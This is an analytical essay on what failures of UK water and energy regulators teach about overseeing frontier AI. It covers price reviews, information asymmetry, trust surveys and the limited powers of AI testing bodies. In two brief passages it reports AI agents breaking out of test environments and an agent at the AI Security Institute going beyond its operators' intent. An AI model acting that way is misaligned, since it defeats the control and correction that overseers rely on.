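# What the failures of UK utility regulators teach about regulating frontier AI

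## Who oversees water, energy and frontier AI?

Specialist public bodies oversee the private companies that supply most of Britain's water and energy. They limit prices, issue pollution permits, check that tap water is safe, and can fine or prosecute companies that break the rules. The water regulators have lost much of the public's confidence. Sir Jon Cunliffe, whom the government asked in 2024 to review the sector, wrote in the foreword to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025) that no single change, however radical, would restore trust.

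Governments are building bodies to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some of these bodies only test models, while others can enforce laws. All of them know far less about the companies' business than the companies do, a problem that water and energy regulators have had for more than thirty years. Water regulation in England and Wales offers the fullest record of how that can go wrong, and energy regulation offers a second.

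### Why water and energy have regulators at all

Water supply is what economists call a natural monopoly, a market in which one company can meet all the demand more cheaply than two or more could. Most of the money goes into pipes, reservoirs and treatment works, and their cost rises much more slowly than the number of homes they serve. A second set of water mains under the same street would cost about as much as the first and bring no household any more water. Gas pipes and electricity wires are natural monopolies too, but selling gas and electricity to households is not, which is why people can change their energy supplier but not their water company.

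An unregulated owner of the only pipes could raise prices or let the pipes decay, because customers could not switch to another supplier. State ownership is one answer, and Scotland kept it for water. England and Wales chose another in 1989, when the government sold the regional water authorities and gave an economic regulator the job of limiting what the new owners could charge. Simon Wilde, a consultant who once worked at the energy regulator, told peers that an economic regulator's job is to get the service to customers at the lowest possible cost while letting companies recover their costs and earn the return that private investors require (Industry and Regulators Committee, *Regulators and growth*, 2025). Customers overpay if the regulator lets companies charge too much, but the network gets too little investment if the limit is too low.

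Water companies face price limits because they are monopolies, but they would need pollution permits even if they had competitors. Discharging untreated sewage saves a company money and harms swimmers, anglers and wildlife downstream. Customers also can't tell by taste whether their water contains lead. Preventing these harms calls for a different sort of regulator from one that limits prices.

Wilde sorted regulators into four types: economic regulators, market regulators that police how firms compete and sell, technical regulators of health and safety, and prudential regulators that monitor whether firms are financially sound. Frontier AI bodies are mostly of the technical type, and none of them caps chatbot prices. Dan Elliott, another economist at the same hearing, made a point that also applies to AI. Elliott said that when economists weigh personal harm against economic benefit, their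 answers tend not to match public opinion, because the public puts more value on avoiding harm. Elliott concluded that regulators weighing the two need political guidance on how much weight to give to avoiding harm.

### Who does what in water and energy

The Environment Agency issues the permit that limits what a sewage works in England may discharge into a river, and it can prosecute the company for breaking the permit. Ofwat, the economic regulator, decides how much the company may collect from customers to run and improve the works. If the river crosses a protected nature site, Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, also has a say. If another company takes drinking water from the river downstream, the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees the safety of that water at the tap. The Consumer Council for Water speaks for customers and takes up their complaints, but is not a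 regulator. In Wales, Natural Resources Wales does the environmental work.

Parliament gave each regulator its powers by statute, and Ofwat's come chiefly from the Water Industry Act 1991. Dividing the work among several regulators causes problems because, as Cunliffe pointed out, one set oversees environmental results while another decides how companies deliver and pay for them. The Independent Water Commission therefore recommended merging Ofwat, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water functions of the Environment Agency and Natural England into a single regulator for England.

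The government accepted many of the commission's recommendations in a white paper in January 2026, but it has yet to put a Water Bill before Parliament. MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee gave the merger only tentative support in *Reforming the water sector* (2026), published in November, and asked for the new framework to be in place by 2030. The old bodies will carry on until it is. The MPs also singled out drinking water as one of the few parts of the system that works relatively well, and wanted the new regulator to keep the best of the small inspectorate that oversees it.

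Ofgem regulates energy in England, Scotland and Wales, and it has two jobs. It limits what the owners of gas pipes and electricity wires may charge, much as Ofwat does for water. It also licenses the suppliers that bill households, and since 2019 it has capped the price of their default tariffs. Suppliers compete, so this second job has little to do with natural monopoly. It includes monitoring whether suppliers are financially sound, which is why Wilde counted Ofgem as partly a prudential regulator.

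### How a price review works

Every five years Ofwat decides how much each water company may spend and collect from customers. The process runs roughly like this:

1. Each company sends Ofwat a business plan, with the sums it wants to spend and the results it promises, such as fewer leaks and less pollution.
2. Ofwat compares the companies with one another. Since none of them has a competitor, it uses statistical models of the whole industry to estimate what an efficient company in the same circumstances would spend.
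3. Ofwat sets the return that investors may earn on the money tied up in the company's assets, and adds this to the efficient costs to get the revenue the company may collect.
4. It publishes a draft, hears objections and makes a final decision. A company that rejects the decision can have the Competition and Markets Authority look at it afresh.
5. Over the next five years the company keeps part of whatever it saves against its allowance and bears part of any overspend. It also gains or loses money according to how it performs against its targets.

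Suppose, for example, that Ofwat values a water company's assets at £5 billion and allows a return of 4 per cent, which gives investors £200 million a year. The company may also recover £250 million for wear on the assets and £450 million for day-to-day running. It can then collect £900 million a year, so if it has two million customers, the average bill is £450. Raising the allowed return to 5 per cent would add £50 million a year, or £25 to the average bill.

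In its latest review, finished in December 2024, Ofwat allowed water companies about £104 billion of spending for 2025 to 2030. Average bills are to rise by about 36 per cent before inflation.

The comparison in step 2 is clever because it creates a sort of competition between companies on paper. But it can only show that one company costs more than the others, so it won't reveal a problem if they all neglect their pipes. The Independent Water Commission found that this benchmarking dominates the price review, and proposed a supervisory approach alongside it, in which a dedicated team follows one company closely.

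### AI bodies that test and AI bodies that enforce

The best-known AI oversight bodies cannot make a company do something it does not want to do. For readers who know water regulation, it is worth checking whether each AI body has this power.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises ministers but has no statutory powers. It grew out of the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), called it the first body of its kind in the world in *Artificial intelligence update*. Its purposes are to understand what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they carry, to help developers make models safer before release, and to give government independent evidence. In July 2026 the government broke up the science and technology department that housed it. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which also took on the job of spreading AI through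 the civil service (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*). AI growth and investment went to the business department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency, and it tests models and advises under voluntary agreements with developers.

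The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act has placed on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and imposing fines, took effect in August 2026. The office can also evaluate models, so at least on paper it combines two roles that the British and American arrangements keep apart.

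Two American states also have frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's emergency services office collects the incident reports, and the attorney general enforces the law in court. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can sue them. Neither law gives these state bodies a staff of model testers comparable to the British institute's.

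In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked the leading American labs to hold back new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute got its access back after 17 days, but unlike a regulator, it had no legal power to demand access during that time. A water company that refused to give Ofwat information would be breaking the law, no matter who had asked it to refuse.

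*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap seems the most serious, because if the institute finds a dangerous flaw, it cannot stop the release. It has to rely on persuasion, or on a minister who has no specific power over frontier models either.

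Working by agreement has some advantages. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and has recruited technical talent into government on lower pay than the private sector offers. A lab may also be more willing to show a flaw to a body that cannot fine it. Legal power is not enough by itself, since Ofwat and the Environment Agency have had plenty of it for decades.

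### Where legislation stands in December 2026

The UK has no law written for frontier AI. In December 2025 the technology minister effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). The government's tone changed after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and reached real systems. In September the AI minister wrote to the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). By October the minister was promising to legislate "wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).

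The government's current bill is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would place duties on essential services such as health, energy and water, and on data centres and IT providers. Ministers are considering whether to use it to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, but as it stands it would regulate a water company's cyber defences and not the training or release of a frontier model. The latest policy statement, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) of 30 November, still relies on voluntary cooperation. Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and set out a plan to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

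The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI either. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes a House bill, H.R. 9925, that could become the first such law. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In October, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president were far from consensus on what government's role should be. AI bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse.

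A federal law might not add to existing oversight. One bipartisan House draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Depending on how courts interpret the ban, it could suspend much of what California and New York have just enacted.

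### Legitimacy, trust and the four failures

Legitimacy, trust and trustworthiness are different things, though people use the words almost interchangeably when they complain about regulators. A regulator has legitimacy when the public accepts its right to make binding decisions, including ones people dislike. It is trusted when the public is willing to rely on it without checking its work. It is trustworthy when it is competent, honest and dependable at its job, whether or not anyone believes it is.

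A person who accepts Ofwat's right to set water bills but expects it to set them badly sees the regulator as legitimate without trusting it. Wilde saw a risk that the government's wish for regulators to promote growth would weaken their legitimacy, because customers may fairly ask whether regulators have started to favour the companies.

Public trust in a regulator can also be higher or lower than the regulator deserves. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent under test at the AI Security Institute went beyond what its operators intended. Narayan told Parliament that the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published what it found. Such news may well lower trust, even though the decision to publish is some evidence of trustworthiness. A body that hid its accidents might be more popular for a while. A regulator could therefore raise its poll ratings without deserving them, and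 the public would be worse off.

Four failures affect whether a regulator deserves trust, and the proposals for reforming water touch on all of them. Information asymmetry means that a company knows more about its costs, assets and risks than the regulator does. In his foreword, Cunliffe asks for far greater clarity about the health of the pipes, more than three decades after privatisation. Reliance on company data is a separate weakness, because a regulator can hold a great deal of information that all came from the companies it is judging. Water companies in England take and report the samples that show whether they comply with their permits, an arrangement called operator self-monitoring. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee wants more verification of the information companies supply.

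Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator is steered towards the interests of the industry it regulates, with or without corruption. The same MPs are particularly worried that it could happen to the new water regulator, which would work much more closely with companies than Ofwat has. The remaining failure is slow and weak punishment. The MPs wanted regulators to force failing companies into turnaround programmes faster, rather than impose ever larger fines, and to back this with a real threat of special administration, in which a court takes control of the company from its owners while the water supply continues. British law has no equivalent for frontier AI developers, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment among ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

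## How did Ofwat and Ofgem lose the public's trust?

Nearly all the surveys on this question ask people about their water or energy company rather than its regulator, so they are good evidence of when trust fell but not of whom people blame.

The longest series comes from the Consumer Council for Water (CCW), which asks household bill payers every year how much they trust their own water company, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.37 in 2023 and 6.28 in 2024, according to DJS Research's *Water companies struggle to rebuild public trust, according to latest research*. It fell to a record low of 6.07 in CCW's *Water Matters 2026* (2026). Trust fell for 13 of the 19 companies and regional brands in the survey.

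Ofwat and CCW also run a joint survey about particular parts of the service, and it shows larger falls than 0.3 points in two years. Ofwat's *Customer trust and satisfaction in water companies falling* covers the results for 2021 and 2023, and CCW has published those for late 2025.

| Share of customers in England and Wales who | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust their company to do what is right for the environment | 31% | 23% | 28% |
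| are satisfied with water services | 65% | 58% | 55% |
| are satisfied with wastewater services | 56% | 49% | 47% |

Trust on the environment has recovered a little since 2023, while satisfaction has kept falling. More people still trust the water industry than distrust it. The consumer group Which? found in August 2025 that 42 per cent trusted it and 28 per cent distrusted it, though that was its worst result for water in more than ten years.

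### What the storm overflow monitors revealed

The best-known complaint against the water companies is that they release untreated sewage, but for most of the time since privatisation nobody knew how often they did it because most storm overflows had no monitor. Only 7 per cent had one in 2010, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025). By the end of 2023 the companies had met a government target to fit one to every overflow. The usual monitor records when a discharge starts and stops, but not how much comes out.

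The National Audit Office attributed the increase in reported sewage spills in England partly to extra monitors and partly to heavy rain in 2023 and 2024. If a river has ten overflows that each spill 30 times a year, the official count is 30 with one monitor and 300 with ten, although the river is no dirtier. The average number of spills per overflow fell between 2019 and 2022. By 2024 the Environment Agency had spill data from about 14,000 overflows, which spilled 31.8 times each on average, or roughly 445,000 times in all.

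Trust fell during the same period. After a survey in late 2022, Ofwat wrote that customers' trust had been shaken amid concern about untreated sewage, drought and leaks. The share of customers satisfied with their company's efforts to protect the environment dropped from 45 per cent in 2022 to 33 per cent in 2023.

None of these surveys separates the effect of the monitors from the effects of the drought or of the campaigns and news stories that used the monitors' figures. But the companies' measured performance had hardly changed. Since 2015-16, the median company has had about 30 pollution incidents a year per 10,000 kilometres of sewer. If the companies' conduct was roughly steady while public opinion got worse, the most likely explanation is that people had learned more about that conduct.

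In that case the public had trusted the companies more than they deserved, and the monitoring data corrected that. Overflows exist to stop sewage backing up into homes during storms. The monitors showed that some also spill in dry weather, mostly because of blockages, when there is no rainwater to dilute the sewage. *End Sewage Pollution*, by Surfers Against Sewage, puts these dry spills at more than 187,000 hours in England in 2025. The figures also reflected badly on the Environment Agency, which had permitted thousands of overflows without requiring a monitor on most of them.

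More data does not necessarily keep lowering trust. Surfers Against Sewage counted 288,649 sewage releases in 2025, about a third fewer than the 2024 figures imply, though 2025 had one of the driest springs on record. Trust on the environment was slightly higher by then than in 2023, but CCW's general trust score still fell.

Bodies that oversee AI should expect the same effect when they start counting problems. If California receives more reports of serious AI incidents next year than in 2026, that may be because developers have become better at reporting them. A regulator that doesn't explain this in advance will probably get the blame for the increase.

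### The official verdicts of 2025

In an April 2025 report on the water regulators, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that consumers' trust was at its lowest since monitoring began in 2011. (DJS Research, which carries out the interviews, says the trust data begin in 2015.) Burst mains, supply interruptions and pollution incidents had not improved significantly since 2015-16. But leakage had fallen by 10.6 per cent over six years, and drinking water remained among the best in the world.

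The National Audit Office concluded that the environment department, Defra, and the regulators had not encouraged water companies to spend enough. Companies were replacing water mains so slowly that renewing the whole network would take 700 years. The audit office also noted that companies had completed 8,780 environmental protection actions required by the Environment Agency over five years. The agency had visited 1 per cent of the sites, making fewer than 90 visits.

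The Office for Environmental Protection, which checks whether public bodies obey environmental law, made a more damaging finding. It concluded that Defra, the Environment Agency and Ofwat had all failed to comply with that law in regulating storm overflows, according to The Water Report's *Regulation takes the hit as Government pledges a rapid water reset* (2025). People who suspected that the regulators were not doing their job on sewage were right, and the failure was more serious than most would have guessed. The office closed its investigation in July 2025, on the grounds that the three bodies had already put much of this right and that larger reforms were coming.

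The Independent Water Commission published its final report the same month. In *Speech on the Independent Water Commission final report*, Cunliffe said the existing regulators "have not achieved what is needed and will not achieve what is needed". For much of the previous 20 years, governments had encouraged Ofwat to regulate lightly and keep bills down. Ofwat also lacked the powers and skills to supervise how companies financed themselves, which let some owners load their companies with risks that served private interests. The Environment Agency lacked the people, skills and technology to hold the industry to account. Cunliffe said the companies and their owners also bore a large part of the responsibility.

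Ministers agreed at once to abolish Ofwat. Steve Reed, then the environment secretary, told Parliament that Ofwat had failed to protect customers from mismanagement and waterways from record pollution. As The Water Report pointed out, pollution is the Environment Agency's job. Ofwat had some responsibility for sewage, because it funds the sewers and can penalise companies that run them badly, but it was also blamed for the Environment Agency's failures. Countries that divide AI oversight between a testing institute, an enforcement office and several older regulators should assume that neither the public nor ministers will keep track of which body does what.

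### What has happened to the reform

More than sixteen months later, Ofwat still exists. In the January white paper and again in the King's Speech in May, the government promised a law to replace it. On 25 November the Cabinet Office postponed the Water Bill to "next year" in *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (2026). A week later no Bill had appeared, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. The party is in opposition and had its own rival Bill to promote, but its account agrees with the Cabinet Office's on the timing.

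The commission wanted nine regional authorities with real power over what water companies invest in, and Cunliffe insisted they must not be "talking shops". The government has instead asked mayors and council leaders to set up eight regional water councils. Hardy (2026), in *Regional water councils*, said these would identify local priorities and "shape" planning. The Liberal Democrats call them powerless talking shops. Draft regional plans are not due until summer 2027, so it is too early to say whether that criticism is right.

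Ownership, which the government had excluded from the commission's work, is also back under discussion. The Bill is to repeal the limits on government shareholdings in the large water and sewerage companies, all currently below 3 per cent, according to Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026). The Cabinet Office now speaks of bringing essential services back into public control and moving powers from public bodies to ministers' departments. This is hard to reconcile with a strong and independent water regulator.

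In their November report, MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee left open whether to reverse privatisation, noting that some of their recommendations would not apply if the government did so. For the current system, they asked that the new regulator make its decisions in full view of the public, and that their committee oversee the appointment of its chair and chief executive. In *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), the committee also called for the regulator to have a clear duty to inspect sewage works and pipes.

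Ministers have told the public that Ofwat failed, yet it is overseeing the largest investment programme since privatisation. *Water reform* (Gill and Haile, 2025) warned that governments often underestimate the work involved in replacing a public body, including the difficulty of keeping good staff at an organisation with no future. Ofwat will find it harder to keep them the longer its replacement is delayed.

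### Did something other than sewage do the damage?

The Independent Water Commission's *Interim report* blamed the loss of trust on pollution, financial difficulties, mismanagement and failing infrastructure, and on a feeling that people far away were making the decisions. Critics add rising bills, private ownership, poor direction from ministers and cuts to regulators' budgets. More than one of these explanations can be true, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

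Higher bills probably deepened the distrust, most recently in 2025, but they did not start it. The average household's bill rose by 26 per cent in April 2025. In CCW's survey after that, the share of customers who thought their charges fair fell by nine points to 44 per cent, and the share who found them affordable fell from 74 to 63 per cent. But trust on the environment had dropped sharply between 2021 and 2023, and it was higher again in late 2025, when customers were already paying the new bills.

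Differences between companies are more informative. At the end of October 2026, the Environment Agency published its 2025 ratings of the nine large English water and sewerage companies. Together, the companies earned 16 of a possible 36 stars, the lowest total since the ratings began in 2011. The table below shows the ratings, as the Liberal Democrats listed them, beside CCW's trust scores for 2025.

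| Company | Environment Agency stars (out of 4) | Trust score (out of 10) | Change in trust since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northumbrian | 2 | 7.02 | +0.11 |
| Wessex | 2 | 6.87 | −0.15 |
| Anglian | 2 | 6.45 | −0.01 |
| Severn Trent | 4 | 6.45 | −0.16 |
| United Utilities | 2 | 6.23 | −0.34 |
| Yorkshire | 1 | 5.96 | −0.54 |
| South West | 1 | 5.13 | −0.29 |
| Southern | 1 | 5.08 | −0.66 |
| Thames | 1 | 4.74 | −0.38 |

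The four companies with one star are also the four that customers trust least. These ratings came out months after the survey, so customers cannot have been reacting to them, but some of the same companies had scored badly in earlier years and already had bad reputations. Ratings and trust match less closely among the best-rated companies. Severn Trent has the best environmental record but only a middling trust score. The samples are also small. CCW's *Trust in water companies hits a new low* gives a total of just over 3,500 people, an average of fewer than 200 per company, so gaps of a tenth of a point mean little.

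Companies that supply only drinking water also score higher. The eight water-only brands in CCW's survey average about 6.6, compared with 6.0 for the nine in the table, without weighting for size. South East Water is the exception at 5.64, which shows that a company can lose customers' trust even if it doesn't handle sewage.

Dividends explain less of the loss of trust than the public argument suggests. Water companies paid out an average of 9 per cent of equity a year between 2015 and 2020, more than twice the 4 per cent Ofwat had assumed. Over the next four years the average fell to 3.5 per cent, and trust fell too. People may be angry about old dividends they have only recently heard about, especially when a company such as Thames Water is deep in debt and asking for more money. In the joint survey, the share who thought companies put profit before customers rose from 33 per cent in 2021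 to 40 per cent in 2025.

Wales offers a partial test of private ownership. Dŵr Cymru, which serves most of the country, has no shareholders and pays no dividends. Its trust score of 6.66 is above average but lower than those of Northumbrian and Wessex, which have private investors, and it fell by 0.2 in the latest survey. The west of England offers a neater comparison, because South West Water owns Bristol Water. Bristol scores 6.90 and South West 5.13, so companies under the same ownership can have very different reputations, although Bristol has the advantage of not running any sewers.

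These comparisons can't show whether people would trust publicly owned water companies more, because England has none. They also don't account for people who object on principle to private profit from water. The commission's call for evidence drew more than 50,000 responses, and Cunliffe said a large number of them expressed concern about the profit motive. Cleaner rivers or a tougher regulator would only partly satisfy people who think private profit from water is illegitimate.

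Few customers would notice poor direction from ministers or thin budgets, but both help explain why the regulators did badly. Defra set new environmental ambitions for the water industry in 2023 but worked out the cost only for storm overflows, and no regulator has a duty to make sure that the country has one coherent plan for water. Cunliffe's remark about light regulation and low bills is the more telling criticism, because it implies that Ofwat was partly doing what governments wanted, even though the public held Ofwat responsible for the results.

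A lack of money explains the Environment Agency's failures better than Ofwat's, because water companies pay Ofwat's costs through their licence fees. In July 2025, The Water Report cited reports that staff shortages had forced the cancellation of thousands of pollution tests in English waters within three months. More money would have paid for more inspectors at the agency, but it would not have given Ofwat the legal powers over company finances that Cunliffe said it lacked.

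### Do people distrust the regulators as well?

There is surprisingly little direct evidence of how much the public trusts the regulators. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report* refers to restoring public confidence in the sector "and its regulation", and Mondaq's *Independent Water Commission final report* reports the commission's view that the regulatory framework largely lacks public confidence. Those judgements come from people who heard a great deal of evidence, and they are probably right. But neither source gives a figure to compare with CCW's 6.07, or with what people thought of Ofwat in 2010.

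Many people may have had no opinion of Ofwat before the sewage scandal. In older research for the National Infrastructure Commission, workshop participants tended to assume that regulation already protected their basic interests. In the joint survey of late 2025, 32 per cent of customers wrongly believed that they could switch to another water company, up from 25 per cent two years earlier. Someone who believes that has little reason to think about an economic regulator. Public confidence in Ofwat before the scandal seems to have been closer to an unexamined assumption than to trust, and people seem to have dropped that assumption when they had reason to examine it.

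People also tend to think worse of the water industry as a whole than of the part they know. In a YouGov poll of more than 6,500 people, described by Frost in *Cavendish launches major new insight report on public trust in water*, most thought the industry was in trouble nationally but rated their own taps, pipes and rivers more highly. In a poll of more than 4,000 people for CIWEM's *A deep dive into public perceptions of the UK’s water sector*, 84 per cent saw water pollution as an issue, yet 61 per cent trusted their own company to act in consumers' interests and 35 per cent did not. A water company can earn some goodwill each time clean water comes out of the tap, but Ofwat has no such daily contact with the public, so its reputation depends almost entirely on news coverage, which has been bad.

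The energy sector shows that companies and their regulator can have very different reputations. Ofgem's reputation suffered when a series of energy suppliers collapsed from 2021, and again over the forced fitting of prepayment meters. Yet in the 2024 edition of CCW's survey, energy suppliers were more trusted than water companies for the first time. According to CCW, customers in late 2025 were more willing than before to recommend their gas and electricity suppliers and less willing to recommend their water company. At the time, 81 per cent of consumers told Which? that they were worried about energy prices. Competition may partly explain why energy suppliers are rated better than water companies, because a household that dislikes its energy supplier can leave, and its opinion then stops counting against that company.

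None of those figures measures trust in Ofgem, so the case that it has lost the public's trust is weaker than the case against Ofwat and rests more on what politicians say. In November 2026 Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, promised to restore public oversight of both energy and water, and the Cabinet Office blamed slow and overlapping regulation for raising costs and holding back investment. Ministers have plainly lost patience with how Britain regulates its utilities. It is less clear whether energy customers feel the same about Ofgem, or think about it much.

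Unlike Ofwat, the Drinking Water Inspectorate still "commands significant public respect", according to the Independent Water Commission. This is the commission's impression, not a polling result, but it is consistent with the high quality of the water. The inspectorate oversees the same privately owned, indebted companies as Ofwat, which suggests that private ownership alone isn't enough to ruin a regulator's reputation. Its job is narrower than Ofwat's, with standards that can be checked in a laboratory, and the companies mostly meet them.

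## Why did regulators know less than the companies, and do AI testers have the same problem?

Ofwat, the water regulator, often can't tell whether a company asking for more money needs it, for example to replace worn-out pipes, or simply wants it. Ofwat admitted to an information asymmetry in *Expenditure allowances* (2025), part of its defence when five companies appealed against its 2024 price review. It relies on what companies put in their business plans and annual reports, or send when asked.

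In the 1980s, while Britain was selling its utilities, economists worked out that a regulator that knows less than the companies it regulates will usually overpay some, underfund others or weaken their incentive to cut costs. They also found that well-chosen contracts can reduce these problems.

### A company that needs £80 million or £100 million

Suppose a company needs either £80 million or £100 million to run its network for a year. The two figures are equally likely, and only the company knows which is right. If the regulator asks, the company will say £100 million either way.

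If the regulator believes the company and allows £100 million, the work will get done. But half the time the company needs only £80 million and keeps the other £20 million, so customers overpay by £10 million on average. If the regulator allows £80 million instead, customers never overpay, but half of such companies are £20 million short and will probably put off maintenance, because few customers will notice for years.

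David Baron and Roger Myerson, in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), studied a regulator that never finds out a company's true costs. They proposed making exaggeration less profitable. A company that reports high costs may charge a higher price, but it sells less. A company with low costs would lose profitable sales by pretending its costs were high, so the regulator can get it to report truthfully for a smaller reward. As a result, customers of companies whose costs really are high pay more and get less than they would if the regulator knew the true costs.

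Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole gave the regulator more to work with in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). Their regulator can see afterwards how much the company spent, but not whether a low figure came from easy conditions or hard work. It does best by offering a menu of contracts and letting the company choose. In the example, the menu might be:

- a fixed £90 million, with the company keeping whatever it does not spend
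- £50 million plus half of whatever the company spends

A company that needs £100 million takes the cost-sharing contract, which pays it exactly that, because the fixed sum would leave it £10 million short. A company that needs £80 million would make £10 million under either contract, but it takes the fixed sum because it can then keep all of any further savings instead of half. The regulator can therefore tell from each company's choice whether it needs £100 million or £80 million.

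| What the regulator offers | Company that needs £80m | Company that needs £100m | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | £20m profit | breaks even | £10m |
| £80m | breaks even | £20m short | none |
| The menu | £10m profit | breaks even | £5m |

The menu halves the overpayment and still covers every company's costs. But the low-cost company collects £10 million because it knows something the regulator does not. Economists call this an information rent. The high-cost company keeps only 50p of each pound it saves, so it has less reason to look for savings. If the regulator covered three-quarters of spending instead of half, it could cut the fixed sum to £85 million and the average overpayment to £2.5 million, but the high-cost company would then keep only 25p of each pound it saved.

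In practice, the regulator also has to know that the range runs from £80 million to £100 million before it can set the terms, and it has to trust the company's accounts. Price reviews also repeat, so a company that reveals low costs in one can expect a lower allowance in the next, which gives it a reason to hide them. Ofgem began using menus in 2004 and Ofwat in 2009, but Ofwat dropped them for its 2019 review and relied mainly on comparing companies with one another.

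### Benchmarking as a substitute for knowledge

Andrei Shleifer set out the case for such comparisons in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). If the regulator bases each company's allowance on what the others spend, a company gains nothing by exaggerating its own costs, and it profits by spending less than they do. Ofwat bases funding for day-to-day operations on the companies with the third or fourth lowest costs, according to the National Audit Office, so most of the others have to cut their costs to stay within it.

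Comparing costs works well if the companies are alike. If nine companies each run similar networks for £80 million, the regulator can ask a tenth to justify a request for £100 million. The tenth may have a good reason, such as older pipes or more difficult soil, and Ofwat lets companies claim extra for unusual costs. These claims rose from less than 1 per cent of the allowance for running and maintaining networks in the 2019 review to about 6.5 per cent in 2024, according to the Independent Water Commission.

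A worse problem is that Ofwat's statistical models mostly use past spending. If every company has been spending £90 million a year on networks that need £100 million, the models will estimate the efficient cost at about £90 million, and the next review will repeat the shortfall. Ofwat considered using the companies' forecasts instead, but feared the companies would inflate them.

Most companies opposed using forecasts too. Anglian Water worried that companies would influence the benchmark Ofwat used to judge them. Northumbrian Water thought customers might pay twice for the same maintenance, and Southern Water doubted that companies could produce consistent data in time. When Northumbrian and Southern appealed in 2025, they complained that Ofwat had not looked far enough ahead. Ofwat replied, with some justification, that they had reversed their position. For the 2024 review, Ofwat added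 £3.9 billion for costs that are hard to predict from past data, including energy and the replacement of water mains.

Ofwat was right to suspect that companies' requests depend partly on what they expect to get. Another volume of Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances* (2025) notes that the five companies that appealed had since raised their requests by more than £1 billion. The companies may have discovered new needs or improved their bargaining position, and a statistical model can't show which.

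Ofwat had plenty of paperwork but lacked some basic facts. The trade body Water UK told MPs that companies had spent £250 million on the 2024 review and filled 55,000 pages, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). When companies appealed against the 2019 review, there was no suitable industry-wide data on the cost of reducing leaks, according to Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances cost adjustment claims*. The Environment Agency had a similar difficulty. It told the Independent Water Commission that about 2,700 environmental projects in the 2024 review were eligible for a comparison of several options, but companies had presented more than one option for only 22 per cent of them. The agency therefore could not compare alternatives for the other projects.

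Water UK also complained that Ofwat had been without a chief engineer since 2005. Water companies fund Water UK, so it has an interest in blaming the regulator, but the Independent Water Commission agreed that Ofwat had relied too heavily on data and statistical models. The Commission wanted regulation to be less desk-based, and its proposed supervisory approach would give roughly equal weight to the models and to the judgement of staff who know the company.

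That balance may be hard to keep. Thames Water (2025) complained that the Competition and Markets Authority's provisional decision on the appeals was even more data-driven than Ofwat's. The authority has less time and industry knowledge than Ofwat, and a model is easier to defend than an intuitive judgement about a company's network.

### What nobody knew about the pipes

In 2008 Ofwat made every water company assess the condition and remaining life of its assets and the cost of replacing them, in the only full revaluation since privatisation. Ofwat expected the results to lower the amount customers pay for wear and tear, but they implied a large increase, which would have raised bills significantly.

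Ofwat was not satisfied with the companies' evidence, and it had good reason to be suspicious, because a company gains by making its assets look worn. It adjusted the charges for some companies but did not apply the results to all of them, and it did not ask for another revaluation at later reviews. The obvious next step was to have someone independent inspect a sample of the assets, but Ofwat did not do anything close to that until 2026.

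Ofwat told the Independent Water Commission that this charge spreads the cost of past investment over time and does not have to match the physical wear on pipes. It said a financially resilient company can borrow or raise money from shareholders if maintenance costs more than the charge brings in. It also called full revaluations burdensome. The National Audit Office's finding that 10 of the 16 companies did not earn enough to cover their interest payments in 2023-24 weakens the argument about borrowing. Scotland, by contrast, now links bills more closely to the cost of renewing assets, after finding that planned investment met only 40 per cent of the need.

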